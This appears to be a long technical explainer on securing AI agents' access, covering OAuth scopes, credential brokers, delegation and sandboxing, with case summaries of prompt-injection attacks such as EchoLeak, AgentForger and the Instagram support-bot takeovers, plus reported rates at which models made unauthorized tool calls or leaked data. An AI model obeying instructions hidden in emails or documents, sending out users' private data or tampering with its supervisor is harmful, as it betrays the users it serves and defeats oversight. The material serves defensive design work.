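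The attack misused the agent's ability to run code. The system had no barrier between the contents of an email and the part that executes programs. A warning from the model could not replace that barrier, because it depended on the model recognising the attack in time. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the vendor has resolved it. The test did not send out any of the owner's data, so it does not show how much an attacker could have taken.

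Permission to read email can also give access to other accounts, because many services sign people in by emailing them a link. Cyber Security News (2026) describes research on AI browser agents which found that an attacker who obtained a sign-in link from a victim's Gmail could take over the victim's Claude.ai account. That account could then give the attacker access to the victim's other connected services.

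The clearest case outside the trifecta is an attack that hackers actually carried out. Meta had given an AI support assistant the power to help people recover Instagram accounts. The hackers asked it to link other people's accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. Willison (2026) had trouble believing the story until several sources verified it, and he thinks it hardly counts as prompt injection. CoderLegion's *How the Meta AI Support Bot Became a Confused Deputy*, a post on a community site, dates the takeovers to June 2026 and lists the Obama White House account and senior US Space Force accounts among those taken.

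The attackers only needed the assistant to change one field in the account. It didn't have to read a hostile document or send private data. The assistant had permission to change the account and the person asking did not, which is the confused-deputy condition that Siu and colleagues described. Ordinary software could have enforced the missing check by requiring proof of ownership, such as a code sent to the address already on file, before the assistant could make the change.

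Hidden text could cause the same kind of damage. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a column by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Instructions in the document lead the agent to replace a customer's email address with the attacker's and request a password reset, even though every credential involved is valid and narrowly scoped.

| Case | Private data within reach | Attacker's text among the material the model reads | Way to send data out |
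|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats | Email | Address of an image |
| GitHub MCP server | Private repositories | Public issue | Public pull request |
| ChatGPT's package store | Connected Gmail account | Notes in the store | Notes in the store |
| AgentForger | Mail, files and chats | No: the text arrived as the user's own request | Email |
| Claude for Chrome, faked click | Mail, a document and the calendar | No: Anthropic wrote the tasks | Not part of the demonstration |
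| Manus | Connected Gmail account | Email | Not part of the demonstration |
| Instagram support assistant | Not needed | No: the attacker made the request directly | Not needed |

The trifecta therefore works well as a warning about leaks, but removing one part of it does not make an agent safe. If Ruth's assistant could push code but not send data out, a stranger's email might still lead it to damage the software her customers run.

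### What attackers are known to have done

Apart from the Instagram takeovers, the best evidence of real-world use among these cases comes from a phishing campaign. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Barracuda, an email security company, described the campaign on 7 October 2026. The emails showed recipients a conventional lure with a password-protected attachment. They also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that might summarise them, intended to make the emails look legitimate or urgent.

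Barracuda found that someone is sending emails with hidden instructions for assistants, but it did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its finding also does not show that any assistant followed the instructions. If one did, restricting its tools would not have been enough, because an assistant that can only read and summarise email can still mislead its user into opening the attachment.

Most reports on the demonstrated flaws describe no known attacks on users. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says that nobody had detected abuse of AgentForger. How reliable these reports are depends on what the vendor could see. Microsoft may have had good records, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. A victim would have had much less evidence, because the attacker's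 email could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. Some press accounts do not clearly distinguish demonstrations from attacks. Fox News wrote that hackers had "briefly weaponized" ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in an attack called ShadowLeak, which stole Gmail data, but it credited the discovery to researchers at Radware. OpenAI patched the flaw in August 2025, about two months after the researchers found it.

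These cases don't allow a good estimate of how often attackers hijack agents. Many were published by companies that sell security products, which naturally publish the attacks that worked. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. That is good evidence that capable people can find these flaws when they look, which is what a designer choosing an agent's permissions most needs to know.

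## How narrow can an agent's credentials be made?

Ruth can limit what a stranger's email can do by narrowing her assistant's credentials. How narrow she can make them depends largely on the services that issue them. Most large services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to her account without giving it her password.

### From consent to token

Suppose Ruth connects the assistant to her mail through an MCP server, a program that offers the mail service's functions as tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, sets out how the assistant gets its token:

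1. The assistant's software calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply can list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The software opens Ruth's browser at an authorization server, which issues the tokens. Ruth signs in there and agrees to the request.
3. The authorization server sends a code back to the software through the browser.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret that it created at the start, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
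5. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the server checks it each time.

The token's scopes limit the kinds of operation the assistant may request. Its audience is the server it is meant for, and any other server must reject the token. Its expiry limits how long a thief could use it, which is why the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens.

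Token expiry gives Ruth only limited protection. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again. According to *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026), most providers end an app's access only after it has fetched no data for six months, and a few never end it. A hijacked assistant also needs only a few seconds to do harm, so it can act before its access token expires.

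### Scopes that are wider than the task

When Ruth asks whether her accountant has replied, the assistant needs to read messages from one person, but Gmail has no scope limited to one sender. Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes one scope for reading mail and another for metadata, such as senders and dates. Google also has narrower scopes for add-ons, which apply only while the user has the add-on running, but they don't suit an assistant that has to search a mailbox. Google describes `gmail.send` as "Send email on your behalf", and it covers any message to any address.

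Google classifies the scopes for reading mail as restricted and the scope for sending it as sensitive, a lower category. That ranking is reasonable for an ordinary app, since reading exposes years of correspondence. For an agent that can already open private documents, permission to send mail may be more dangerous than permission to read it.

Google Drive's general read-only scope covers every file in the account. A narrower scope covers only files that the user opens or creates with the app. This works well if the user picks the file, but not if the agent has to find it. GitHub's classic OAuth scope for private code, `repo`, lets an agent read and write to every repository the user can access, but GitHub also issues tokens limited to selected repositories.

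Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and compared the data each app requested with the data it seemed to need. They judged that 50 of the 62, or 81%, requested too much. The source code was not public, so two of the researchers separately inferred each app's needs from its description and then settled their differences. The figure therefore depends on their judgment, though the excess was often obvious. Some note-taking apps, for example, could write anywhere in Drive but needed only particular folders.

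The developers are only partly to blame for requesting broad access. One travel feature that Li and colleagues examined looks for flight confirmations, but it has to request access to all of a user's messages because Gmail offers no narrower permission that would work.

The proposed remedy, OAuthHub, runs on the user's phone or computer. It fetches data under the broad permission, filters it, and gives the app only what the developer declared. This is practical because few apps need data at unpredictable times. Of the 62 apps, 36 needed it when the user did something, 19 on a schedule and 7 only at installation. An assistant like Ruth's also works mostly when she asks, so it rarely needs permission that lasts all day. But its developer can't declare in advance which data it will need, because that changes with each request.

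### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Software can request fewer of the scopes that services already offer. Choosing them is not straightforward, because a service often accepts any one of several scopes for the same method (a single operation, such as fetching a message). Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods work this way. The software must then choose a set of scopes that covers every method in the task and allows as little else as possible.

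They treat this as an optimisation problem. Let *Aᵢ* be the set of scopes that the service accepts for the *i*-th method in the agent's plan. Let *xₛ* be 1 if the software requests scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *cₛ* be the cost of that scope. The solver then has to

minimise Σ *cₛxₛ*, subject to Σ *xₛ* ≥ 1 over the scopes *s* in *Aᵢ*, for every method *i*.

It searches for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that includes at least one acceptable scope for each method. Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of methods it allows.

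Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find the accountant's message and label it "tax". The task needs two methods, searching mail and applying a label, and an imaginary mail service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Search mail, view contacts | 2 |
| Labeller | Apply a label, create a label | 2 |
| Organiser | Search mail, apply a label, delete mail | 3 |

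The solver picks Organiser, which covers both methods on its own with a weight of 3. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately would give Reader and Labeller, with a total weight of 4.

MiniScope runs this calculation on the agent's plan and asks the user to approve any scope that she hasn't already granted. She can refuse, or allow it once, for the session or permanently. A checker outside the model then blocks any call that goes beyond the permissions she has granted. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The model adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks for permission to delete, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

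Language models were worse than the solver at choosing scopes. Given the same information, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The tests used ten real services, but a language model invented the requests.

Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones for changing and deleting mail. Scopes covering 32 methods would have been enough. Claude's Gmail connector requested no extra permissions. These figures date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

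This approach interrupts the user. In simulated Gmail use over three months, MiniScope needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user. It is also not designed to stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted. If Ruth has approved reading documents and sending mail for the morning's work, the stranger's request for the contract needs no new permission, so Ruth sees no prompt.

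### When there is no single smallest set

The solver's answer for Ruth's label, Organiser, allows fewer methods but isn't clearly better, because it lets the assistant delete her mail. Reader and Labeller together allow four methods instead of three, but the extra ones only view contacts and create labels. Neither choice allows everything the other does, so neither is strictly smaller. If Ruth counted deletion as ten methods, Organiser's total would be 12 and the solver would choose Reader and Labeller. Zhu and colleagues allow methods to have different weights, but somebody has to set them.

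Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish to check how often a task has more than one minimal set of scopes. A sufficient set counts as minimal if no other sufficient set allows only some of the same methods. There was more than one minimal set for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables and for 29.8–33.3% of those built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services.

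In one real case, an agent has to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes will do:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

MiniScope's cost rule would select `bigquery` because it allows fewer methods. A company more worried about damage than disclosure might prefer the other. Minimal sets of permissions can differ much more in how many operations they allow. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal set allows 6 operations and another allows 265.

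Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't show which permission to choose. For one task, a permission that gives access to 11 operations has the same rating as one that gives access to 355. Six frontier models did better than such a scale, though not reliably. They chose a minimal set of permissions in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of them another available set was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

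Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents encounter the problem. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. An administrator at a large company could use them, but Ruth probably couldn't, and a sensible default from the vendor would help her more.

An assistant's permissions can also grow over time. When its token lacks a scope it needs, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can identify the missing scope, and the assistant's software then requests a new token. Under the MCP specification, that request should include the earlier scopes, so that the software doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, links this rule to long-running tasks that need more privileges as new information arrives. Accumulating scopes may do little harm within a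 single task. Xu found that a program that took the narrowest scope at each step ended with a minimal set in 98.8–99.5% of simulated Google workflows. But an assistant that once needed to send a reply may still be able to send mail when the user next asks it only to read. MiniScope avoids this by discarding a session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user made them permanent.

### More specific than a scope

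An OAuth scope describes a kind of operation, not a particular one. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a bank scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. Several extensions to OAuth make tokens more specific.

Resource indicators let the software name the server that a token is for, called its audience, and MCP requires them. If a malicious server receives Ruth's token, it can't use it to call another service that checks the token's audience.

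Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another to use with the next service. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) explains that the new token can record the chain of delegation. The mail service can then see that the assistant is acting for Ruth, instead of seeing only Ruth.

Rich authorization requests come closest to what Ruth needs, because they can include actual values, such as the contract's file name and the recipient's address. Services have been slow to support them. Li and colleagues point out that a provider must change its interface without breaking existing apps, and give developers a long time to adapt. *Beyond OAuth* objects that if every call needs its own authorization, the user ends up confirming every step. Its proposed replacement, PAuth, tries to avoid this by working out the permitted values from the user's original request.

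### Why an MCP server must not pass on a token

The current MCP specification forbids Ruth's MCP server from forwarding the token it received from the assistant's software to the mail service, though that would be the easiest way to make the call. The server may accept only tokens issued for itself, and it needs a separate token from the mail service's own authorization server to call the mail service.

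The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons not to forward tokens. A service that receives a forwarded token may rely on a check that the MCP server never made. The service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

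Some dangers remain even with separate tokens. Suppose the MCP server is a proxy that many programs use to reach the mail service. It identifies itself to the mail service with the same client ID whichever program is calling. When Ruth first approves access, the mail service leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved this client ID.

An attacker can now register his own program with the proxy and get Ruth to open a link that starts a request for access. The mail service recognises the proxy's client ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then issues its authorization code to the attacker's program, which can use it to reach Ruth's mail.

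This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, though no language model is involved. The proxy has only one identity for all its callers, so it uses Ruth's approval on behalf of the attacker's program, which she hasn't approved. Unlike the contract email case, this one can be fixed completely in ordinary software. The proxy must keep a list of the programs each user has approved, and get the user's consent for a new one before it contacts the mail service. The July 2026 revision deprecates the kind of automatic registration that the attack relies on but keeps it for compatibility, so proxies that still support it need this check.

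Authorization is optional in MCP. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote servers, in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An assistant might read a contract and ask a sub-agent to format the summary. If the assistant passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also read the user's mail and push code, and any hostile text in the contract may reach an agent with all of those permissions. The usual rule, called attenuation, is that a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's.

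Dantuluri and Sundi looked for built-in limits on a hijacked agent's authority in four popular ways of building agents. They ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks had no such limits and left the matter to the developer. MCP offered partial protection through audience restrictions and short-lived tokens, but had no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. They also checked nine existing standards against eight requirements of their own, including revocation and a complete audit trail, and found that none met all eight.

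They then built a broker, a component outside the model that checks each call, and measured how many of 8,100 imaginary actions a hijacked sub-agent could reach. The sub-agent could reach all of them with a shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the broker allows only the actions in the sub-agent's task. Their company sells a related product. The claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks is also too broad, because it can block only those that exceed the delegated authority.

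Google researchers and others introduced macaroons in 2014 as tokens that any holder can restrict further. The holder adds a restriction, called a caveat, such as "only this file" or "only until five o'clock". The token's signature depends on every caveat, so a later holder can't remove one without invalidating the signature. The assistant could therefore narrow its own token before giving it to the formatter, without contacting the service that issued it.

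*DelegateGuard*, a system that Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe in *DelegateGuard*, applies the same idea to more than files and times. A grant names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further times it may delegate. A parent can create a child grant only if

*data*(child) ⊆ *data*(parent), *operations*(child) ⊆ *operations*(parent), *destinations*(child) ⊆ *destinations*(parent),

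the child's purpose falls within the parent's, and the child has fewer delegations left. Software outside the model checks every action against the grant. If Ruth cancels the task, the software also revokes every grant descended from it, so a sub-agent that was waiting in a queue can't start work later. The purpose is only a label such as "summarise contract/format", and DelegateGuard makes no attempt to judge what an agent really intends.

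Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, with hostile text in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. In a multi-turn test, a small open model leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. The protected model still completed all 45 ordinary tasks. Stronger models might leak less without protection, but DelegateGuard's decisions don't depend on the model.

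In a related test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard at preventing leaks. But DelegateGuard blocked all ten attempts either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed all ten.

These results depend on the original grant being well written. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to it "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, because each child could inherit that destination.

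### What a valid token leaves out

All nine remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such leaks cannot be prevented by a check based on who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, by which operation and to which destination, if it ignores the content and amount of what the agent sends. If such a check permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret when those other details are the same. A further check has to examine what the comments contain to tell them apart.

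A similar limit applies to Ruth's contract, even if its proper recipient is allowed to read all of it. Suppose her assistant holds the best tokens available. They expire in five minutes, work only with her mail and document services, name the assistant as acting for her, and allow it only to open this contract and send one message. The stranger can still receive the contract if the model chooses the recipient after reading the stranger's email. A rich authorization request could fix the recipient in advance but, like a capability, it would help only if the email did not influence the choice. The mail service would accept the token whether or not it did.

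## What does a broker check before a tool call runs?

A broker between the model and Ruth's mail service can stop a call that the service would accept. The broker can hold the credentials, so that neither the model nor any program the agent runs has them, and it can decide whether to allow each call. Many products do both. Holding the credentials only prevents their theft, so the broker must also check each call to prevent misuse.

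### Holding the credentials

An agent that can only propose tool calls never has access to credentials, but one that can also run programs might, because a program can usually read the files and settings of its machine, where developers often leave keys. NVIDIA says that in OpenShell, its open-source system for running agents, a supervisor outside the agent's environment holds the real credentials and adds them to a request only after the request has passed its checks. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Airlock*, a design that builds on OpenShell, that a service may still leak a credential by repeating parts of the request in its response.

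A broker can also issue a new, short-lived token for each action. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman promotes his own draft standard for this. In his example, an agent that looks after cloud servers gets a token that can only read monitoring data and expires after 60 seconds. To query a database, it has to ask the broker for another token. Hartman claims that an attacker who hijacks the agent before then can't reach the database, because no credential for it exists yet. This is true of an attacker who only steals the token, but a hijacked agent can request the next one as usual, and Hartman's broker approves low-risk requests automatically. The token's short life doesn't prevent such a request, though the broker might refuse it if it is unusual.

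Another precaution is to tie the token to a secret key that the agent's software holds, so that the token is useless without the key. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends this but notes a gap in DPoP, the standard for it. The software's proof that it holds the key covers the type and address of each web request, but not its body or the tool's arguments. Ruth's mail service could therefore use the proof to confirm that her assistant's software asked it to send a message, but not to confirm the recipient.

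None of these measures stops the contract email, since the stranger never needs to hold the token.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes per-call authorization from "capability gating", which decides only which tools the agent has. Developers often confuse the two. (The term is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities.) Many systems also check that the arguments have the right form, but that check accepts the stranger's email address as well as the accountant's.

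An audit reported in June 2026 covered three sets of software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The auditor read specific versions of their public code to see whether anything checked a tool call's argument values against a policy before the tool ran, and refused the call by default. All three limited which tools the agent had, but none made this check by default.

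LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. It waits for human approval only if a developer has added that step. LlamaIndex works similarly, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it returns an error to the model without recording a security event. The Stripe toolkit has a fixed list of actions and relies on a restricted key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

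Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and a companion test produced the same result in LlamaIndex.

The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, Mellafe Zuvic. It covers particular versions of the products and leaves out any checks Stripe may make on its own servers. Zuvic attacked no live service and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products, but anyone can check his reading against the public code. Fault is harder to assign. A general-purpose library can't know which bank accounts belong to a merchant, so someone else has to supply that rule, but the library could refuse to run a payment tool until someone does.

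### One call, step by step

Mellafe Zuvic's broker, ScopeGate, runs the missing check in ordinary code, without a language model. Suppose Ruth's policy allows her assistant to send mail only to her accountant and to client addresses on file. After reading the stranger's email, the model proposes to send him the contract.

1. ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. Sending mail is listed, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool or a misspelled name.
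2. ScopeGate compares each restricted argument with its list of allowed values. The stranger's address isn't on the list of recipients, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the mail tool never runs.
3. If the address had been on the list, ScopeGate would next check any sum of money. An email has none, so this check would not apply. For a refund, the amount *a* would have to be a finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ the ceiling in the policy.
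4. For a tool that changes something, the policy can require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate refuses the call if trusted software has not supplied one.
5. ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check that applies. If the checking code itself fails, it refuses the call.

In the published algorithm, the fourth check tests only whether a key is present, so the receiving service still has to detect whether it has already received that key.

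The second check treats each argument separately. If Ruth's policy lists two clients as recipients and both clients' contracts as attachments, ScopeGate will let the assistant send one client's contract to the other. To prevent this, the policy would need a rule about which contracts can go to which recipients. The recipient list also stops the assistant from answering a new customer until someone adds the customer's address.

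The broker's check is reliable only if the model cannot change the policy. If the model could add a recipient to the list, the stranger could use his email to get his own address added. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy content that comes from model output, even from an earlier session, and requires the policy to stay fixed during a conversation. These rules do not specify who writes a suitable policy for each task.

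The broker must also run exactly the call it checked. In Silverlock's design, the broker fixes the complete request, including the recipient and any arguments that affect its reach, before deciding whether to allow it. The broker then executes that request itself, so nothing can change an argument in between.

### How well did ScopeGate do?

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways of getting past ScopeGate, such as look-alike letters, invisible characters, the wrong type of value and missing idempotency keys. The final version blocked them all. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a value used for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN exceeds a ceiling returns false, so a rule that refuses only amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The corrected rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by allowing only finite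 numbers within the range.

In a second test, a language model attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. These results mainly show that the code correctly compares values with a list, not that someone can write a good list for a real business. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to rule out frequent mistakes in daily use.

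Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a test of 27 models that measured how often each attempted an unauthorized call after reading hostile text. The average was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models, though individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These are rates of attempts, because the test environment blocked every harmful action.

In a separate comparison of attack wordings, the model GLM-4.7 made the unauthorized call in 28% of trials when the hostile text was a crude request, and in every trial when the text described the call as a necessary part of the user's task. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because all the attacks were single-turn and came from Mellafe Zuvic's own collection. But a developer who tests a model only with crude attacks could easily overestimate its safety.

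### Checking what comes back

A broker that checks only requests can still give the model more data than the task requires. If Ruth's assistant needs one date from the contract, the document service may return the whole file, including the client's bank details.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that holds the credential for the service behind it and checks traffic in both directions. The proxy can refuse a call, hold it for an outside decision, or allow it, perhaps after narrowing the search. It can also remove records or fields from the response and mask sensitive text before the model sees it.

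Two policies govern each call. The owner of the data sets the maximum, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it. Let *R*(*S*) be everything that the owner's policy *S* allows, *R*(*S*, *A*) what remains after the agent's policy *A*, and *R*(*C*) what the credential allows. Then

*R*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *R*(*S*), and every call that runs lies in *R*(*C*) ∩ *R*(*S*, *A*).

Millstone and colleagues prove this under several conditions, including that every call goes through the proxy and that the agent can't choose which identity it presents to the proxy. If it could choose, it could avoid its own policy and get the owner's maximum permissions.

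The evaluation covered 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents given six written data-handling rules failed in 57.6% of trials. With the same rules and the proxy, they failed in 0.2%. When each scenario counts equally, the reduction is smaller, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

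The written rules mostly affected the answers. They cut the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. An agent that has read a secret could still put it in a later tool call, even if it keeps the secret out of its answer.

Filtering the responses was essential. When the proxy controlled only calls and whole records, 46.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%, and the remaining controls, mostly on sensitive text, raised it to 100%.

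The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

The agent still inferred some information about the values the proxy had removed. In four trials, it worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another, it searched a hidden field for different fragments and used the number of matches to tell which ones were present. The tests used no live services. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of this system in production.

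A broker of this kind also needs a description of what each part of a request or response means. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write and maintain the description.

### Where the broker runs

According to Mellafe Zuvic, ScopeGate can run inside the agent's application, in a separate process on the same machine, or at a network gateway. He argues that placement doesn't affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through the check. But that condition is much easier to meet in some of these locations than in others.

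A check inside the application is fast and has access to the tool's name and all its arguments. Microsoft offers such checks in its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of libraries that was in public preview in April 2026. The toolkit applies a policy to each call before the call reaches an MCP server and, by Microsoft's own measurements, typically adds less than a millisecond. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions. But it doesn't yet connect one permitted call with the next, so it would treat opening the contract and mailing it as two unrelated requests. To argue for the toolkit, Microsoft cites an internal test of 60 prompts in which agents that had only written safety instructions broke the policy 26.67% of the time.

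If the agent can run its own programs, a check in the same application is exposed to tampering. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that an agent that gains control of its supervisor can get around the policy or alter the logs. OpenShell runs the supervisor separately, for example in its own container, and blocks every network path from the agent's environment except the one to the supervisor. According to NVIDIA, the controls still apply to code the agent generates and to other programs it starts. For some kinds of traffic, including MCP, the supervisor can let an agent read through a service but not write.

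A network gateway covers all traffic that passes through it, whichever program sent it. But encryption hides the contents, so often only the destination is visible to the gateway. Silverlock notes that a gateway can enforce a rule about the recipient or the operation only if the protocol reveals that information or the gateway is trusted to decrypt the traffic. He therefore wants checks in both the agent's software and the network, built separately enough that a fault in one is unlikely to disable the other.

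Airlock, the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The processor keeps each machine's memory private, even from the system that hosts them. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through the supervisor's. Even if an attacker takes over the agent's entire machine, the supervisor still enforces the policy, keeps the real credentials and records what the agent does.

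This protection increased the average time across 12 tasks by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, and the connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. These figures are approximate because the researchers used a development board that imitates the necessary processor features in software, as no commercial processor had them.

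| Placement | What the check can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Tool names and full arguments | Programs that contact a service directly |
| Separate process or container | Network requests, and the operation for some protocols | Anything that happens after an attacker takes over the host |
| Network gateway | Destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | A harmful message to a permitted destination |
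| Separate protected virtual machine | File and network requests | Misuse of a permitted service |

Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorized services from their guarantees. Airlock would also need a rule about recipients, like ScopeGate's, to stop the contract email.

### A way around the check

Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation is especially hard to achieve for an agent that can run code. Suppose Ruth's assistant can open documents and send mail only through a broker, but can also run the tests in her code repository. If the test code can connect to any server on the internet, it can send the contract there without a tool call. The broker may have checked every call correctly and still have no record of the transfer. Silverlock warns that checking tool calls achieves nothing if the agent can open any connection.

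Millstone and colleagues note that if a tool still works when something calls it, the broker has to check those calls even after the tool is removed from the list that the model sees.

Silverlock illustrates the combined approach with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night. At the start, the agent may also contact the processor's support desk. After the agent fetches the confidential report, the system withdraws that permission before the model sees the contents. One of the ledgers contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent's software blocks the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination. The agent can still post its results to the finance team, but only as a status and totals, without free text. Silverlock presents a design and a worked example, so it does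 not show how often the system would block legitimate work.

### The broker as a target

Storing credentials in one place keeps them away from the agent, but it also gives attackers a single target. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to different model providers, holds the companies' keys for those providers. It concentrates credentials as ScopeGate does, but it doesn't authorize tool calls.

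LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that someone uploaded two malicious versions of its software to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 24 March 2026. They stayed there for about 40 minutes. Both contained code that searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

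Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image fixed the exact version of each package it installed. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) recommends that everyone who ran the malicious versions assume that any credential available to LiteLLM had leaked. Hartman says that the theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities, but gives no source for the number.

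Hartman also says the attack succeeded because LiteLLM kept so many long-lived credentials together. That explains why a successful attack could do so much damage, but the attackers got in through the way the company published its software. No policy on tool calls would have stopped them, because the malicious code ran inside the gateway.

His proposed broker separates the part that approves requests from the part that holds credentials, so an attacker who takes over the approving part gets no credentials from it. The separation helps less if the attacker takes over the credential store. Hartman points out that this attacker can't approve requests, but someone with a stolen working credential can often use it directly with the service, without approval. Airlock has a similar limit. If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the credentials there are no longer safe, and only the log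 entries already stored elsewhere remain trustworthy.

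## Who decides what a given task may do?

A broker can only apply the policy it is given. Ruth's assistant keeps switching tasks, so a policy that suits one request will often be too wide or too narrow for the next. Whoever runs the assistant can write the rules in advance, as with ScopeGate. Alternatively, a language model can derive them from each request, or the user can approve actions as they come up.

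### Rules written in advance

Suppose Ruth keeps her rule about recipients and adds one about attachments:

- allow a message if the recipient is the accountant or a client on file
- forbid a message if it has an attachment from the contracts folder

Either rule would stop the contract email. Ruth can read the rules, test them and predict their effect, and nothing in her inbox can change them. But they don't depend on the task. If she changes insurers and asks the assistant to send the new insurer a signed contract, both rules block the email even though she asked for it. When she asks only whether her accountant has replied, they still let the assistant write to all her clients.

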